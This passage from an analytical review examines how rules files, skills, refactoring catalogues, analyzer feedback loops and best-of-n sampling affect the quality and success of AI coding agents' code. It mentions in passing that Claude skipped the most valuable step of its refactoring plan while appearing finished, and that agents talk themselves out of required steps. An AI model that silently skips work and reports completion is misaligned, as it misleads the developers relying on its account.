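| Rules for a different kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the same kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Community files already written as CLAUDE.md | 56.9% |

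Random rules raised the success rate by 13.8 points, exactly as much as expert rules did. Even rules for building web pages seemed to help with unrelated Python bugs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a page of instructions makes the model work more carefully, whatever the instructions are.

The evidence that rules help is weaker than the table suggests. No single set of rules was significantly better than having none. The argument depends on all seven sets beating the no-rule run, which would be very unlikely by chance if the seven comparisons were independent. But they all use the same no-rule run, so if that run scored low by chance, every set would look good. When the researchers measured the no-rule rate again for their next experiment, it was 60.3%. Against that rate, the agent solved two more tasks with each of two sets, the same number with one, and fewer with the other four.

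The next experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. Success stayed between 59% and 67%, and was highest with 50 rules. This gives no evidence that long rules files reduce task success.

Zhang and colleagues also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18 and measured the effect on 35 of the tasks. Eleven of the removals changed the success rate by five points or less. Of the other seven rules, the three that raised the success rate were all prohibitions, and the four that lowered it were all instructions to do something.

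| Rules that helped | Rules that hurt |
|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features | Read the existing tests for the code |
| Do not install new dependencies unless absolutely necessary | Follow the existing code style |
| Do not modify files unrelated to the issue | Handle edge cases relevant to the issue |
| | Preserve backward compatibility |

The paper takes its title from this pattern, and it advises listing what an agent must not do. Without the first prohibition, the agent solved seven fewer of the 35 tasks. That was the only statistically significant result among the 18 rules, and it would not be significant after correcting for the number of rules tested. The other two prohibitions made a difference of three and two tasks.

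Other results in the same paper cast doubt on the pattern. The agent solved 65.7% of the same 35 tasks with all 18 rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% with none. The researchers also tested each rule alone on 17 tasks that the agent usually solved, and the ban on new dependencies was among the worst, with four failures. Two of the 17 tasks failed even without rules, so small differences in this test mean little. When the researchers compared types of rule, process instructions, such as investigating failed tests, did better than safety rules, by 63.8% to 60.3%.

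All these figures measure task success, not whether the code was simple. The most helpful prohibition targets scope creep, so it may well have made patches shorter, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the patches. A rule can also change the code without changing the success rate. Removing the instruction to keep functions focused and concise led to only one more failed task, but we don't know how long the functions were. The researchers could easily find out by applying Wang and colleagues' bloat ratio to the patches they already have.

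### Whether skills help agents complete tasks

The largest reported benefit comes from *SkillsBench*, which covers 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to finance. People who knew each field supplied skills containing general expertise but no answers to the tasks. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent program with and without the skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

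On the 16 software engineering tasks, the rate rose from 37.6% to 49.2%. This gain of 11.6 points was the second smallest of the eight fields, probably because models have already learned a lot about programming. The benchmark also overstates how much skills would help on an arbitrary task, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

Shorter skills worked better:

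| Skill documentation | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 points |
| Standard length | 21.5 points |
| Detailed | 14.5 points |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 points |

Different tasks came with different skills, so length may not be the only cause. But the large drop suggests that skill authors gain little by trying to cover everything.

Agents did worse when they wrote their own skills. In three combinations of model and agent program, the agent wrote skills first and then tried the task with only those. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, others used up effort on writing them that they needed for the task, and some skills presented errors as fact. *SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the benchmark found a similar gain from expert skills, 16.2 points, but a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written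 ones.

Even expert skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In some cases, the skill prescribed a much more complex procedure than the task needed. Skills can prevent over-engineering, but a skill that gives a procedure without explaining when something simpler will do can also cause it.

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from ordinary programming skills. They chose 98 public skills, matched each with a real project, and had a model write ten requirements that the skill ought to help with. Four combinations of model and agent program attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without. On average, they passed 76.9% of tests with the skills and 76.6% without them.

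To score a skill in one combination, they averaged the changes over its ten requirements:

Δ = (1/10) Σᵢ 100 × (*yᵢ* with the skill − *yᵢ* without it),

where *yᵢ* is the share of tests passed on requirement *i*. They then checked whether the average could be due to luck. If a skill has no effect, each of the ten changes is as likely to be positive as negative. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to assign the signs, and the *p*-value is the share of them that give an average at least as far from zero as the real one. A skill that helped on all ten requirements would have a *p*-value of 2/1,024, or about 0.002, because only the real result and its exact opposite are that extreme.

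At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, up to about five would still cross that threshold by chance, so six is little more than chance alone could produce.

At least one of the six has a convincing explanation. A skill about Viper, a library that loads a program's settings, raised the share of tests passed by 17.7 points and helped in all four combinations. Without the skill, the agent never added the library in half of the runs and wrote its own settings loader instead. This is the same mistake as in the header function from Entropic Thoughts, where the model wrote an encoder that a library already provided. Using Viper probably also saved a good deal of code, but Han and colleagues measured only test results, and the tests required the library.

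The most harmful skill, on asynchronous programming in Python, lowered performance by 17.0 points. Agents copied its templates even when they conflicted with the task, for example by putting required files in the wrong place.

The two benchmarks gave different results partly because their skills were selected differently. The SkillsBench tasks often depended on specialist procedures that the models didn't know. Han and colleagues took popular programming skills from a marketplace, and the models could already do much of what these described. The three models they tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi-K2.6) weren't the strongest available, so the study's result doesn't come from the best models having nothing left to learn.

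Neither benchmark measured code quality. A skill for writing simpler code could be useful without raising the success rate, but both benchmarks would show no effect. The same is true of skills built on Fowler's catalogue of refactorings, which need a separate test.

### Tests of AGENTS.md files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) studied project-specific rules files, some written by language models and some by developers. According to *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), the files written by models did not consistently improve task success, and those written by developers brought only marginal gains. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that agents with these files made more tool calls and cost more to run.

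Lulla and colleagues, by contrast, found that an AGENTS.md file reduced running time and token use, while agents completed about as many tasks. The effect may depend on what the file contains, since a list of the right commands could save an agent some searching, while many extra duties would add work.

Agents can follow their rules even when those rules have little effect on task success. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes an experiment by Xu and Wu with an outdated instruction file that contradicted the code. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in about 90% of their choices. After the researchers added one corrective sentence, the share of choices that agreed with the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. An instruction about a specific choice can evidently change behaviour a great deal.

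Agents still break many of the rules they read. In another experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents followed 67.0% of AGENTS.md rules when they had only the text, and 88.3% when a program checked the rules. McMillan, whose work both surveys cite, found that the structure of a rules file made no detectable difference over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, but that agents followed their rules less as sessions went on.

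A developer who wants simple code might therefore get it early in a long session and lose it later. But this fading can't fully explain the decline in SlopCodeBench, because the agents there received the prompt again at every checkpoint, without the earlier conversation, and their code still got worse.

### Flaws in the skill files themselves

Many public skills don't follow the published advice on how to write them. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) turned recommendations from 29 online sources into a list of 26 "skill smells" and checked 238 widely used skills against it. All but one had at least one smell, and the average was 10.5 per skill.

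The most common smell, in 94% of the files, was having no guidance to stop the agent from talking itself out of required steps. Other smells included having no way to track progress and never telling the agent to consult a person. Hong and colleagues used a language model to detect most of the smells, and it makes a fair number of mistakes, so the exact counts are uncertain.

These smells depart from advice, but Hong and colleagues did not test whether they make agents perform worse. Twenty of the 26 are omissions, so correcting them all would usually make a file longer. In SkillsBench, however, the most comprehensive skills helped least, so some of the advice may be wrong or may suit only complicated tasks.

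Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 138,133 skills against a different list of 31 defects, based partly on the official specification. They found at least one defect in 91.8% of the skills, but the average was only 2.5 per skill. Some defects matter little, such as a heading that repeats the skill's name, which occurred in 44.3% of the files. At least 14.4% of the skills showed signs of being written by a model. That is a concern if these skills resemble the self-written ones in SkillsBench, although developers may have corrected the published skills before releasing them.

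Developers often leave a skill unchanged after adopting it. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,709 copies of skills from the skills.sh registry in other people's projects. About 70% were almost identical to the original, and developers never changed 53% of reused skills after adopting them. Later edits mostly added text, so agents have more to read each time they open an edited skill.

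## Refactoring existing code from a catalogue of techniques

Martin Fowler's book *Refactoring*, first published in 1999 and revised in 2018, is the standard catalogue of ways to restructure code. Each entry has a name, a short before-and-after example, reasons for using the technique, and a list of small steps. For Extract Variable, the steps are to check that the expression has no side effects, store its value in a new variable that can't change, and replace the expression with the variable.

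In *The Second Edition of “Refactoring”*, Fowler writes that the revision kept all but 10 of the original 68 refactorings and added 17. The revised catalogue is shorter than those figures suggest because some entries combine several old ones. *Change Function Declaration*, for example, covers adding an input to a function, removing one, and renaming the function.

Many of the catalogue's techniques come in opposite pairs, and the catalogue as a whole favours neither longer nor shorter code. The reasons in this table are adapted from Playbooks' *Refactoring Catalog*, a skill based on the book.

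| Adds structure | Removes structure | When to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract Function | Inline Function | The function's body is as clear as its name |
| Extract Class | Inline Class | The class does too little to justify its existence |
| Extract Superclass | Collapse Hierarchy | A subclass is no different from its parent |
| Hide Delegate | Remove Middle Man | Too many of a class's methods only pass calls on to another class |
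| Replace Function with Command | Replace Command with Function | An object built to run one operation is too simple to need to be an object |

The last pair is easy to show with an invented example:

```python
# Before
class DiscountCommand:
    def __init__(self, price):
        self.price = price

    def execute(self):
        return self.price * 0.9

total = DiscountCommand(price).execute()

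# After
def discounted(price):
    return price * 0.9

total = discounted(price)
```

The class would make sense if the program had to queue or undo discounts. If it only calculates them, the function does the same job in two lines. The techniques in the middle column undo over-engineering, but the agents that Jiang and colleagues tested rarely inlined anything.

### Skills based on the catalogue

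Playbooks is a website that distributes skills. Its catalogue skill lists 66 techniques, with a code smell and an action for each. The detailed steps are in 66 separate "cookbook" files, which the agent can open as needed. The main file alone is 26.8 kilobytes, or roughly 6,700 tokens at four characters per token, which is more than the recommended maximum of 5,000.

Another skill on the site, Playbooks' *Fowler/Martin Code Refactoring Best Practices*, is much shorter and ranks its 43 rules by importance. It rates extracting methods and classes as "critical", along with keeping functions under 20 lines, and puts removing dead code and inlining variables in the lowest category. It omits Inline Function, Inline Class and Collapse Hierarchy, but recommends several design patterns that add classes. An agent that works down this list will start with extraction, which agents already overuse. However,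 the skill's web page advises choosing the simplest change that solves the immediate problem.

A skill can also teach a way of working. In *Refactoring Patterns*, a skill built on the catalogue, vineethsoma tells the agent to make one small change, test it, commit it and repeat. This could help an agent that would otherwise skip the tests. In one comparison by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini running in Codex installed the testing tools for four of ten requirements without a skill on testing. With the skill, it installed them and ran the tests for all ten, and the share of checks its code passed rose by 41 percentage points. The other three combinations of model and agent program nearly always installed the tools even without the skill, which gave them no consistent benefit.

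No published experiment seems to have compared the same agent with and without a skill based on Fowler's catalogue. Han and colleagues excluded "generative or subjective" skills from their benchmark, which probably ruled out most skills for improving a program's design. *Pomona* (2026) describes a tool at Bloomberg that uses skills to propose small, frequent improvements to code quality, but its evidence is a study of early adoption there. The closest evidence comes from experiments that put parts of the catalogue into prompts, mostly with older models.

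### Whether models already know the techniques

O'Reilly's *Agent Skills Work, but the Research Shows Most Teams Are Building Them Wrong* argues that a skill should contain what a fresh model wouldn't know. By that standard, a skill that summarises a famous book looks redundant, because models have probably seen the book or many descriptions of it.

Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring with LLMs*, tested how much the book's guidance adds to the bare name of a technique. They took the short code examples for 61 techniques from Fowler's online catalogue and asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to refactor them. They also used 53 refactorings that developers had made in two real Java projects, ANTLR4 and JUnit. The models received one of five kinds of instruction:

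- the name of the technique
- the name and two worked examples from the book
- the name and the book's steps
- the name and a formal rule from Ref-Finder, a tool that detects refactorings (for renaming a method, the rule is that one method has disappeared, another has appeared, and their bodies are similar)
- a general goal of making the code more readable and maintainable without changing its behaviour, with no technique named

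In the table, the first figure in each pair is for GPT-4o-mini and the second is for DeepSeek-V3.

| Instruction | Book examples refactored correctly | Real code that compiled | Average lines in the real code afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 54% / 90% | 51% / 39% | 28.1 / 31.8 |
| Two worked examples | not tested | 39% / 41% | 27.0 / 31.9 |
| Steps | 84% / 100% | 44% / 41% | 27.4 / 32.0 |
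| Formal rule | 67% / 100% | 42% / 38% | 25.2 / 32.1 |
| General goal | 30% / 36% | 44% / 47% | 31.4 / 28.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 55 of the 61 book examples when given only the technique's name, and on all 61 when given the book's steps. The steps mainly helped the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, which improved from 33 to 51. Both models may have memorised the examples, which come from the same catalogue as the steps, so the steps may help more or less on unfamiliar code. The formal rules covered only 46 of the techniques, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

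An answer counted as correct only if it applied the technique in Fowler's example, and models given only the general goal had to guess that technique. Their low scores therefore don't mean that they did bad work. The paper's breakdown by technique also contradicts its totals. It gives DeepSeek-V3 a perfect record on 48 techniques, although the model succeeded on only 22 with the general goal.

On the real code, none of the instructions clearly helped. About half the results or fewer compiled. The others often failed because the model saw only a small piece of the project and referred to variables or methods that didn't exist there. Some of the failures were probably not caused by the models. In nearly every run, both models had 48 results from ANTLR4, out of about 180, that Java couldn't split into valid symbols, and these were the same cases for both. The published example has a real line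 break inside quoted text, where Java needs the two characters `\n`. A script that converted those characters into a line break while processing the answers would produce this error.

The models also made the code longer, even when the prompt named and explained a technique. The developers' refactorings left the average length unchanged at 23.7 lines, while the models' versions were 6% to 35% longer.

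Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues conclude that giving a model a general goal can improve code quality more than prescribing a technique, but their evidence is thin. GPT-4o-mini's code had an average cyclomatic complexity of 5.83 with the general goal, compared with 5.99 to 6.12 with the other instructions, but it was also the model's longest code. DeepSeek-V3's code was more complex with the general goal (6.05) than with only the name of a technique (5.88).

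An older experiment, *An Empirical Study on the Code Refactoring Capability of Large Language Models* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2024), also found modest gains. StarCoder2, a small open model, refactored files from 30 Java projects. The refactored code passed 28.4% of unit tests with a plain request, 32.2% when the prompt suggested techniques and defined them, and 34.5% when the prompt included one worked example.

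Newer models probably need less help carrying out a named technique. The *SWE-Refactor* benchmark (2026) bases its definitions partly on Fowler's catalogue and uses a separate prompt for each type of refactoring. GPT-5.1 Codex already scores 75% on it, according to Thillen and colleagues. If a catalogue helps current models, it is more likely to do so by reminding them what to look for.

### Finding opportunities when the prompt names the technique

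The best evidence for that use comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring*. They collected 180 refactorings that developers had made in open-source Java projects, 20 of each of nine types. For each one, they took the developers' finished file, undid only the refactoring, and gave the result to GPT-4 or Gemini 1.0 Pro to check whether the model would make the same improvement. The files were new enough that neither model should have seen them in training.

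They added one hint at a time to the prompt. The table shows how many of the developers' refactorings GPT-4 found.

| Prompt | All nine types | Extract method | Inline method | Inline variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for any refactoring | 15.6% | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| Names the type | 52.2% | 60% | 35% | 25% |
| Also gives the specific reason and an example | 66.7% | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| Also shows only the relevant part of the file | 86.7% | 95% | 100% | 70% |

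Gemini improved from 3.9% to 21.1% when the prompt named the type of refactoring. Because both models had knowledge of these common techniques, much of their failure with the open request came from not searching for the right type.

The improvement overstates how much a catalogue would help in practice, because the researchers based the hints on the answers. They knew when a file needed a variable inlined, and told the model to look for one to inline. An agent with a catalogue would have to decide which of the catalogue's 60 or so techniques to look for, or try them all.

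Trying all nine types would produce many needless edits. When the prompt named a type, GPT-4 proposed 731 refactorings of the requested types across the 180 files, and experienced developers judged 230 of them unnecessary. That is about 1.3 per file from looking for one type, so looking for all nine at the same rate would produce about 11. The real number might be lower, since most files wouldn't contain a good opportunity for every type, but a model told to look for a type may also propose it where it isn't needed.

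The study also gives an early sign of the preference for extraction. In 54 responses from the two models to the open request, Liu and colleagues found 80 refactorings of the nine types, of which 58 were extractions, 18 were renamings and 4 were inlinings. Many of the extractions removed duplicated code, so they may have been worthwhile.

Yet GPT-4 was good at inlining when told exactly what to inline. Developers rated its work as good as the original programmer's or better in 35 of 40 cases, compared with 42 of 60 for extractions and 35 of 80 for renamings. Inlining is more mechanical than choosing a good name, which may explain the high score. This model, at least, inlined too little because it rarely chose to, not because it did it badly. A skill that reminds an agent to look for functions and classes to inline might therefore be more useful than one that explains extraction again.

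Researchers have paid less attention to removing structure. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that they applied Extract Method more often than any other refactoring.

GPT-4 also found fewer refactoring opportunities in longer files, with a correlation of −0.38 when the prompt named the type of refactoring. Agents can let a file grow much longer than a person would normally maintain.

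### Refactoring a 17,155-line file

*The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), published on Fowler's website in July, describes an attempt to fix such a file. The author, a programmer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had built a web application of about 150,000 lines entirely with agents, mostly Claude Code, and had read almost none of the code. The file that handled all database reads and writes had grown to 17,155 lines of Rust, and nearly every database operation in it repeated the same code for making a request and encoding and decoding data.

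The author wanted to know whether refactoring this file would make later changes cheaper. People are difficult to use in such a test because they learn from each attempt, but a fresh agent starts without any memory of the last one. The experiment went as follows:

1. Claude planned a series of refactorings, using the second edition of Fowler's book as its source.
2. A fresh agent added a small feature to the original code, and the author recorded how much text it read and wrote. The feature let users mark items to watch.
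3. The author threw the feature away.
4. Claude carried out one step of the plan, and another fresh agent added the same feature from the same prompt. This continued until the plan was finished.

Claude was prompted to plan refactorings that would "massively reduce the line count of that file" without changing its interface. Its plan had 13 steps. The first six removed duplication, mostly by extracting functions and classes, and the other seven split the code into separate files. Claude skipped part of the splitting and had to do it afterwards, which added two steps.

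| Stage | Lines in the database code | Lines in the largest file | Input tokens for the test change | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 17,155 | 159,564 | 1,705 | 342 s |
| After step 6, duplication removed | 16,469 | 16,469 | 171,251 | 2,036 | 1,353 s |
| After step 8, first files split off | 16,508 | 13,845 | 132,558 | 1,723 | 446 s |
| After step 12, more files split off | 16,550 | 9,269 | 104,080 | 2,050 | 490 s |
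| After step 14 | 16,553 | 7,225 | 107,205 | 2,453 | 523 s |
| After step 15, skipped split completed | 16,608 | 3,695 | 27,360 | 2,113 | 454 s |

Input tokens fell by 83%, although the database code shrank by only 547 lines, or 3%. Removing duplication saved no input tokens, and the agent read slightly more after step 6 than at the start. Input tokens began to fall when Claude split the file, and the last split accounted for 60% of the reduction. By then the code was in 19 files, and the agent could find the few it needed and ignore the rest.

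In SlopCodeBench, longer programs take more effort to extend. Here the effort of reading fell sharply while the program stayed almost the same length, so it depended on how much of the code an agent had to open. Splitting files can therefore make excess code easier to work around without removing it.

The author argues that the early steps still helped because removing duplication revealed sensible places to divide the file, and that cutting it at random would have forced the agent to search many files for the relevant code. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A follow-up could split the original file along the same lines without doing steps 1 to 6, then ask the agent to make the same change.

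### Planned and actual savings

Claude estimated how many lines each of the first six steps would save. The estimate for step 1 below subtracts the 120 lines the new class would add. A minus sign means the code grew.

| Step | Repeated code to remove | Estimated saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sending requests to the database | about 1,080 | 449 |
| 2 | Reading record IDs and building links | about 500 | 144 |
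| 3 | Collecting the results of queries | about 200 | −5 |
| 4 | Searching the fake database used in tests | about 120 | −10 |
| 5 and 6 | Encoding records | 580–680 | 108 |
| Total | | about 2,500 | 686 |

The actual saving was little more than a quarter of the estimate. In step 2, Claude expected 62 blocks of code to shrink from about ten lines to two. The step saved 144 lines, which at that rate would take only 18 blocks, so either the blocks were shorter than Claude thought or it replaced only some of them. Steps 3 and 4 made the code slightly longer because the new helper functions took up at least as many lines as they saved.

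Some extractions could not have saved many lines. For example, 20 functions contained the same one-line expression, which takes the ID from the end of a record's address. Replacing it with a function call removes duplicated logic but hardly any lines. The extraction can still be worthwhile, because a later change to the ID format would need only one edit.

Even the full 2,500 lines would have been only 15% of the file. The plan relied on splitting the file to make it much shorter. This met the literal request, because the prompt asked for fewer lines in that file, not in the whole project. The splits then added 139 lines. A developer who wants less code should ask for a reduction across the project, because otherwise the agent can meet the target by moving code elsewhere.

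### Costs and limits of the experiment

At $3 per million input tokens, the final saving was about 40 cents per change. The author forgot to count the tokens that the refactoring used, but estimates at most five million, including those spent on some unrelated work. If every token were charged at the input price, the refactoring would pay for itself after at most 38 similar changes. Output tokens cost five times as much, so the number could be higher.

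The test change took 342 seconds before the refactoring and 454 at the end, and every measurement in between was also slower than the first. The author suspected slow hotel Wi-Fi, then found that leftover files from earlier builds were slowing the tests considerably. The times are therefore weak evidence about the effect of refactoring.

The token counts are approximate too, because each agent reported how many characters it had read and the author divided by four. If an agent listed the size of a whole file after reading only part of it, the early figures would be too high. Three pairs of steps also have identical results, down to the second, so each pair apparently shares a single measurement. That leaves 13 measurements, each from one run of one small feature in one project. The drop at the end is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but the smaller changes could be. The article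 doesn't report whether the agents' versions of the feature worked.

The author concludes that "Claude was not good at refactoring". Claude edited code with search-and-replace scripts, which often got the indentation wrong. Liu and colleagues propose a tool to avoid such errors. It compares the model's version with the original to identify the model's refactorings, then has a conventional code editor, IntelliJ IDEA, apply them to the original code. The tool reproduced 94.3% of the models' refactorings and avoided all 22 of their buggy results, but they tested it only on common Java refactorings.

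Better tools wouldn't have helped Claude decide what to refactor. The author found that Claude's choices followed from the prompt, which already described the file as too long and probably lacking a shared way of building database queries. Claude skipped the split, which was the most valuable step in the plan, and the author noticed only after six hours and 40 minutes, when Claude appeared to have finished. The author's normal development process also included an explicit refactoring step, but it had never led Claude to improve this file.

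## Automatic checks, repeated sampling and training

Adding a rule to a prompt takes almost no extra computing, but the model has to apply the rule to its own code without help. Developers can instead run an analyzer and send its findings back to the model, generate several solutions and keep the cleanest, or train the model to write cleaner code from the start. These methods all use more computing than a single call, so one that beats a single attempt may do so only because it had more attempts. Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* therefore includes an experiment that gives each method the same number of calls.

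### Sending an analyzer's findings back

*LLMLOOP* (2026) describes a typical feedback loop. The model first fixes compilation errors, then test failures. After that, a static analyzer looks for faults such as unused variables, empty error handlers and unnecessary objects. The model receives the list and edits the code again.

*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and Treude, 2025) used two Python analyzers, Pylint for style problems and likely errors, and Bandit for security problems. In each round, the loop marks a few findings in the code and prompts the model to revise it. The loop then gives the revision a fitness score and discards it if the score has fallen. Any failed test makes the score minus infinity, so if the code passed its tests before, the loop discards a revision that fails one, even if it is cleaner. Within ten rounds, GPT-4o's rate of readability violations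 fell from over 80% to 11%, and its rate of security issues fell from over 40% to 13%. According to Kadam, the pass rate also rose, from 36.7% to 46.6%.

Ten rounds use many tokens. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests a method that uses fewer. It interrupts the model while it is writing, returns to a point before the fault and inserts the analyser's warning. This used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as ordinary generation, whereas loops used up to 24.1 times as many. But when a warning conflicted with the task, models tended to follow the warning and break the program. Two of the three models also often failed when a fix required restructuring the code. The experiment concerned security, but removing an unnecessary layer usually requires restructuring too.

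A shorter list of findings doesn't necessarily mean less code. In this invented example, Pylint reports that the function never uses `currency`:

```python
# Before
def total(prices, currency):
    return sum(prices)

# After
def total(prices, currency):
    _ = currency
    return sum(prices)
```

The second version doesn't trigger this warning, but it has an extra line and still takes the useless input. By default, Pylint also warns about functions without a docstring, and adding one makes the code longer too.

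### Generating several solutions and keeping one

Best-of-n sampling skips the feedback. The model writes *n* solutions to the same task, independently of one another, and a ranking rule picks one. Kadam's rule discards solutions that fail the examples given in the task, then keeps the one with the fewest findings from Pylint, Bandit and a third analyzer, with some findings weighted more heavily than others. Here is an invented case with equal weights:

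| Solution | Passes the visible examples | Findings | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0 | 12 |
| B | yes | 5 | 31 |
| C | yes | 1 | 24 |
| D | yes | 2 | 15 |

The rule picks C, although D is shorter and also works. A developer who mainly wanted less code could rank the working solutions by length instead.

Repeated sampling helps when the model sometimes writes the better version. If it does so a quarter of the time, the chance that at least one of four solutions is the better version is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If it does so only 1% of the time, the chance is about 4%. Best-of-n sampling can therefore filter out an occasional clumsy solution, but it is much less useful against a habit that appears in nearly every attempt.

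### Ten techniques at the same budget

Kadam tested ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models (gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4). Every call counted toward the budget, including calls to a critic or reviewer. For techniques that need only one call, such as adding a quality instruction, Kadam used the rest of the budget to generate more solutions and ranked them by the same rule as best-of-n.

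With only one call allowed, asking for quality raised the number of maintainability issues for all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines, and made the programs 9–14% longer. Asking the model to plan first raised the count by 1.2 to 8.0 per 1,000 lines. Neither instruction changed cognitive complexity much.

The next table gives results for a budget of four calls. Each pair of figures lists Claude Opus 5.5 first and Gemma 4 31B second. The judge is also Claude Opus 5.5, and its instructions correct for length.

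| Technique | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity per function | Judge's rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (one call) | 21.4 / 26.5 | 7.68 / 9.83 | 4.30 / 3.74 |
| Quality instruction | 20.0 / 24.7 | 7.53 / 8.94 | 4.42 / 4.03 |
| Plan first | 18.7 / 23.6 | 7.32 / 8.96 | 4.59 / 4.03 |
| Model critiques and revises its own code | 20.5 / 24.6 | 7.54 / 9.15 | 4.31 / 4.21 |
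| Separate reviewer | 17.8 / 23.1 | 7.01 / 8.82 | 4.47 / 4.16 |
| Style guides and examples in the prompt | 17.3 / 20.1 | 7.66 / 8.60 | 4.52 / 4.16 |
| Analyzer loop | 7.8 / 10.2 | 7.75 / 9.01 | 4.53 / 3.94 |
| Best-of-four | 15.3 / 19.2 | 7.26 / 8.86 | 4.73 / 4.48 |
| Reinforcement learning, then best-of-four | not tested / 12.9 | not tested / 8.39 | not tested / 4.51 |

The remaining two techniques are other kinds of training. Most methods did better than a single attempt, but plain best-of-four, which generates four programs and keeps the highest-ranked one, left fewer issues than any method based on prompts or criticism. Its programs were also 2–13% shorter than single attempts, although length isn't part of the ranking rule.

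Adding the quality instruction to best-of-four made the results worse. Part of the reason may be that the open models wrote their instructed solutions at a lower temperature, which makes repeated answers more alike and leaves less variety to rank. But Claude Opus 5.5 has no temperature setting, and its solutions also had more issues when the instruction was added. Kadam also reran best-of-n at the lower temperature and reached the same conclusions.

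None of the ten techniques reduced average complexity by more than 15% on any model. The analyzer loop removed 61–64% of the maintainability issues, but its reduction in complexity was statistically significant only on gpt-oss-120b. Most of the issues its analyzers report evidently have little to do with branching and nesting. The judge also rated the loop's code below best-of-four's on all four models.

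### Measures that best-of-n did not optimise

Issue counts are biased towards best-of-n, because its ranking rule uses some of the same analyzers that produce the counts. Kadam therefore puts more weight on four other measures, which are complexity, the judge's ratings and two sets of security tests. On these measures, best-of-four matched or beat each of the five methods based on prompts or criticism in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons.

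"Matched or beat" includes many ties. The table below adds up Kadam's counts for the five methods on four models, for a total of 20 comparisons per measure. A difference counts as clear if it falls outside the 95% margin of error.

| Measure | Other method clearly better | No clear difference | Best-of-four clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Judge's rating | 3 | 2 | 15 |
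| Security tests of short programs | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Attacks on web applications | 0 | 9 | 11 |

Best-of-four leads overall because of its results with the judge and on the security tests. On complexity, the measure closest to unnecessary code, the other methods beat it more often than they lost to it. Planning and the separate reviewer each did clearly better than best-of-four on two models and never clearly worse. In Ashrafi's experiment, by contrast, a planning role made code longer and more complex, but those programs were much simpler and came from older models.

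The judge's preference is also uncertain evidence. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly agreed with the first, but when two people rated a sample of the programs, every technique scored within 0.19 points of best-of-four on a five-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that prompting and self-criticism are worth four calls, but it doesn't show that sampling is a better way to get simple code.

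Best-of-four also left fewer maintainability issues than the five rival methods on each of nine other current models, and the analyzer loop roughly halved the number again.

### Effects on whether the code works

Cleaner code failed more tests in some experiments. On HumanEval+, the analyzer loop lowered the pass rate by 5 to 10 points for three of the four models, compared with a single attempt, even though it kept only revisions that passed the visible examples. The loss may be specific to that benchmark, whose problems the models have probably seen in training. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, no technique made a clear difference.

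On larger projects, the analyzer loop had a small but fairly consistent negative effect. Kadam ran the techniques on DeepSWE's feature requests with thirteen models and a budget of four complete agent runs. With the loop, 11 of the 13 models completed fewer tasks than they had in a single run, and the average fell by 2.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 75.2% to 66.2%, the only drop that was clear when considered alone. With best-of-four, eight models improved and five got worse, for an average gain of 0.8 points. All thirteen models worked on the same tasks, so their results are not independent, but the loop is hard to justify if it uses a four-run budget and does worse than a single run.

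Best-of-n has a similar weakness. On both Gemma models, its HumanEval+ pass rate fell as it drew more solutions. The ranking rule tests solutions only on the examples in the task, so a solution that omits an edge case may pass and also have fewer findings. Drawing more solutions makes the rule more likely to select one like that.

### Sixty-six techniques on one model

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Most had looked good in their original papers, and 51 again improved on a single attempt. The techniques were also compared with best-of-n, which used about four calls per task. On the main measure of what each technique was meant to improve, one was clearly better than best-of-n, 22 were clearly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. If all 66 were exactly as good as best-of-n, chance alone would still produce one or two clear wins at a 95% margin of error, since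 2.5% of 66 is 1.65.

CodeChain performed best. It has the model write a program in separate modules and then revise the program using the most representative ones. This raised the Pylint score by 1.35 points out of 10 over a single attempt.

Only 15 of the 66 techniques aimed at readability or maintainability, and the comparison was unfair to them because their main measure was the Pylint score, and best-of-n used Pylint findings to choose its solutions. The other 51 aimed at security or speed, where the main measures were independent of how best-of-n chose its solutions. Their failure to beat best-of-n is better evidence, but it has little bearing on unnecessary code.

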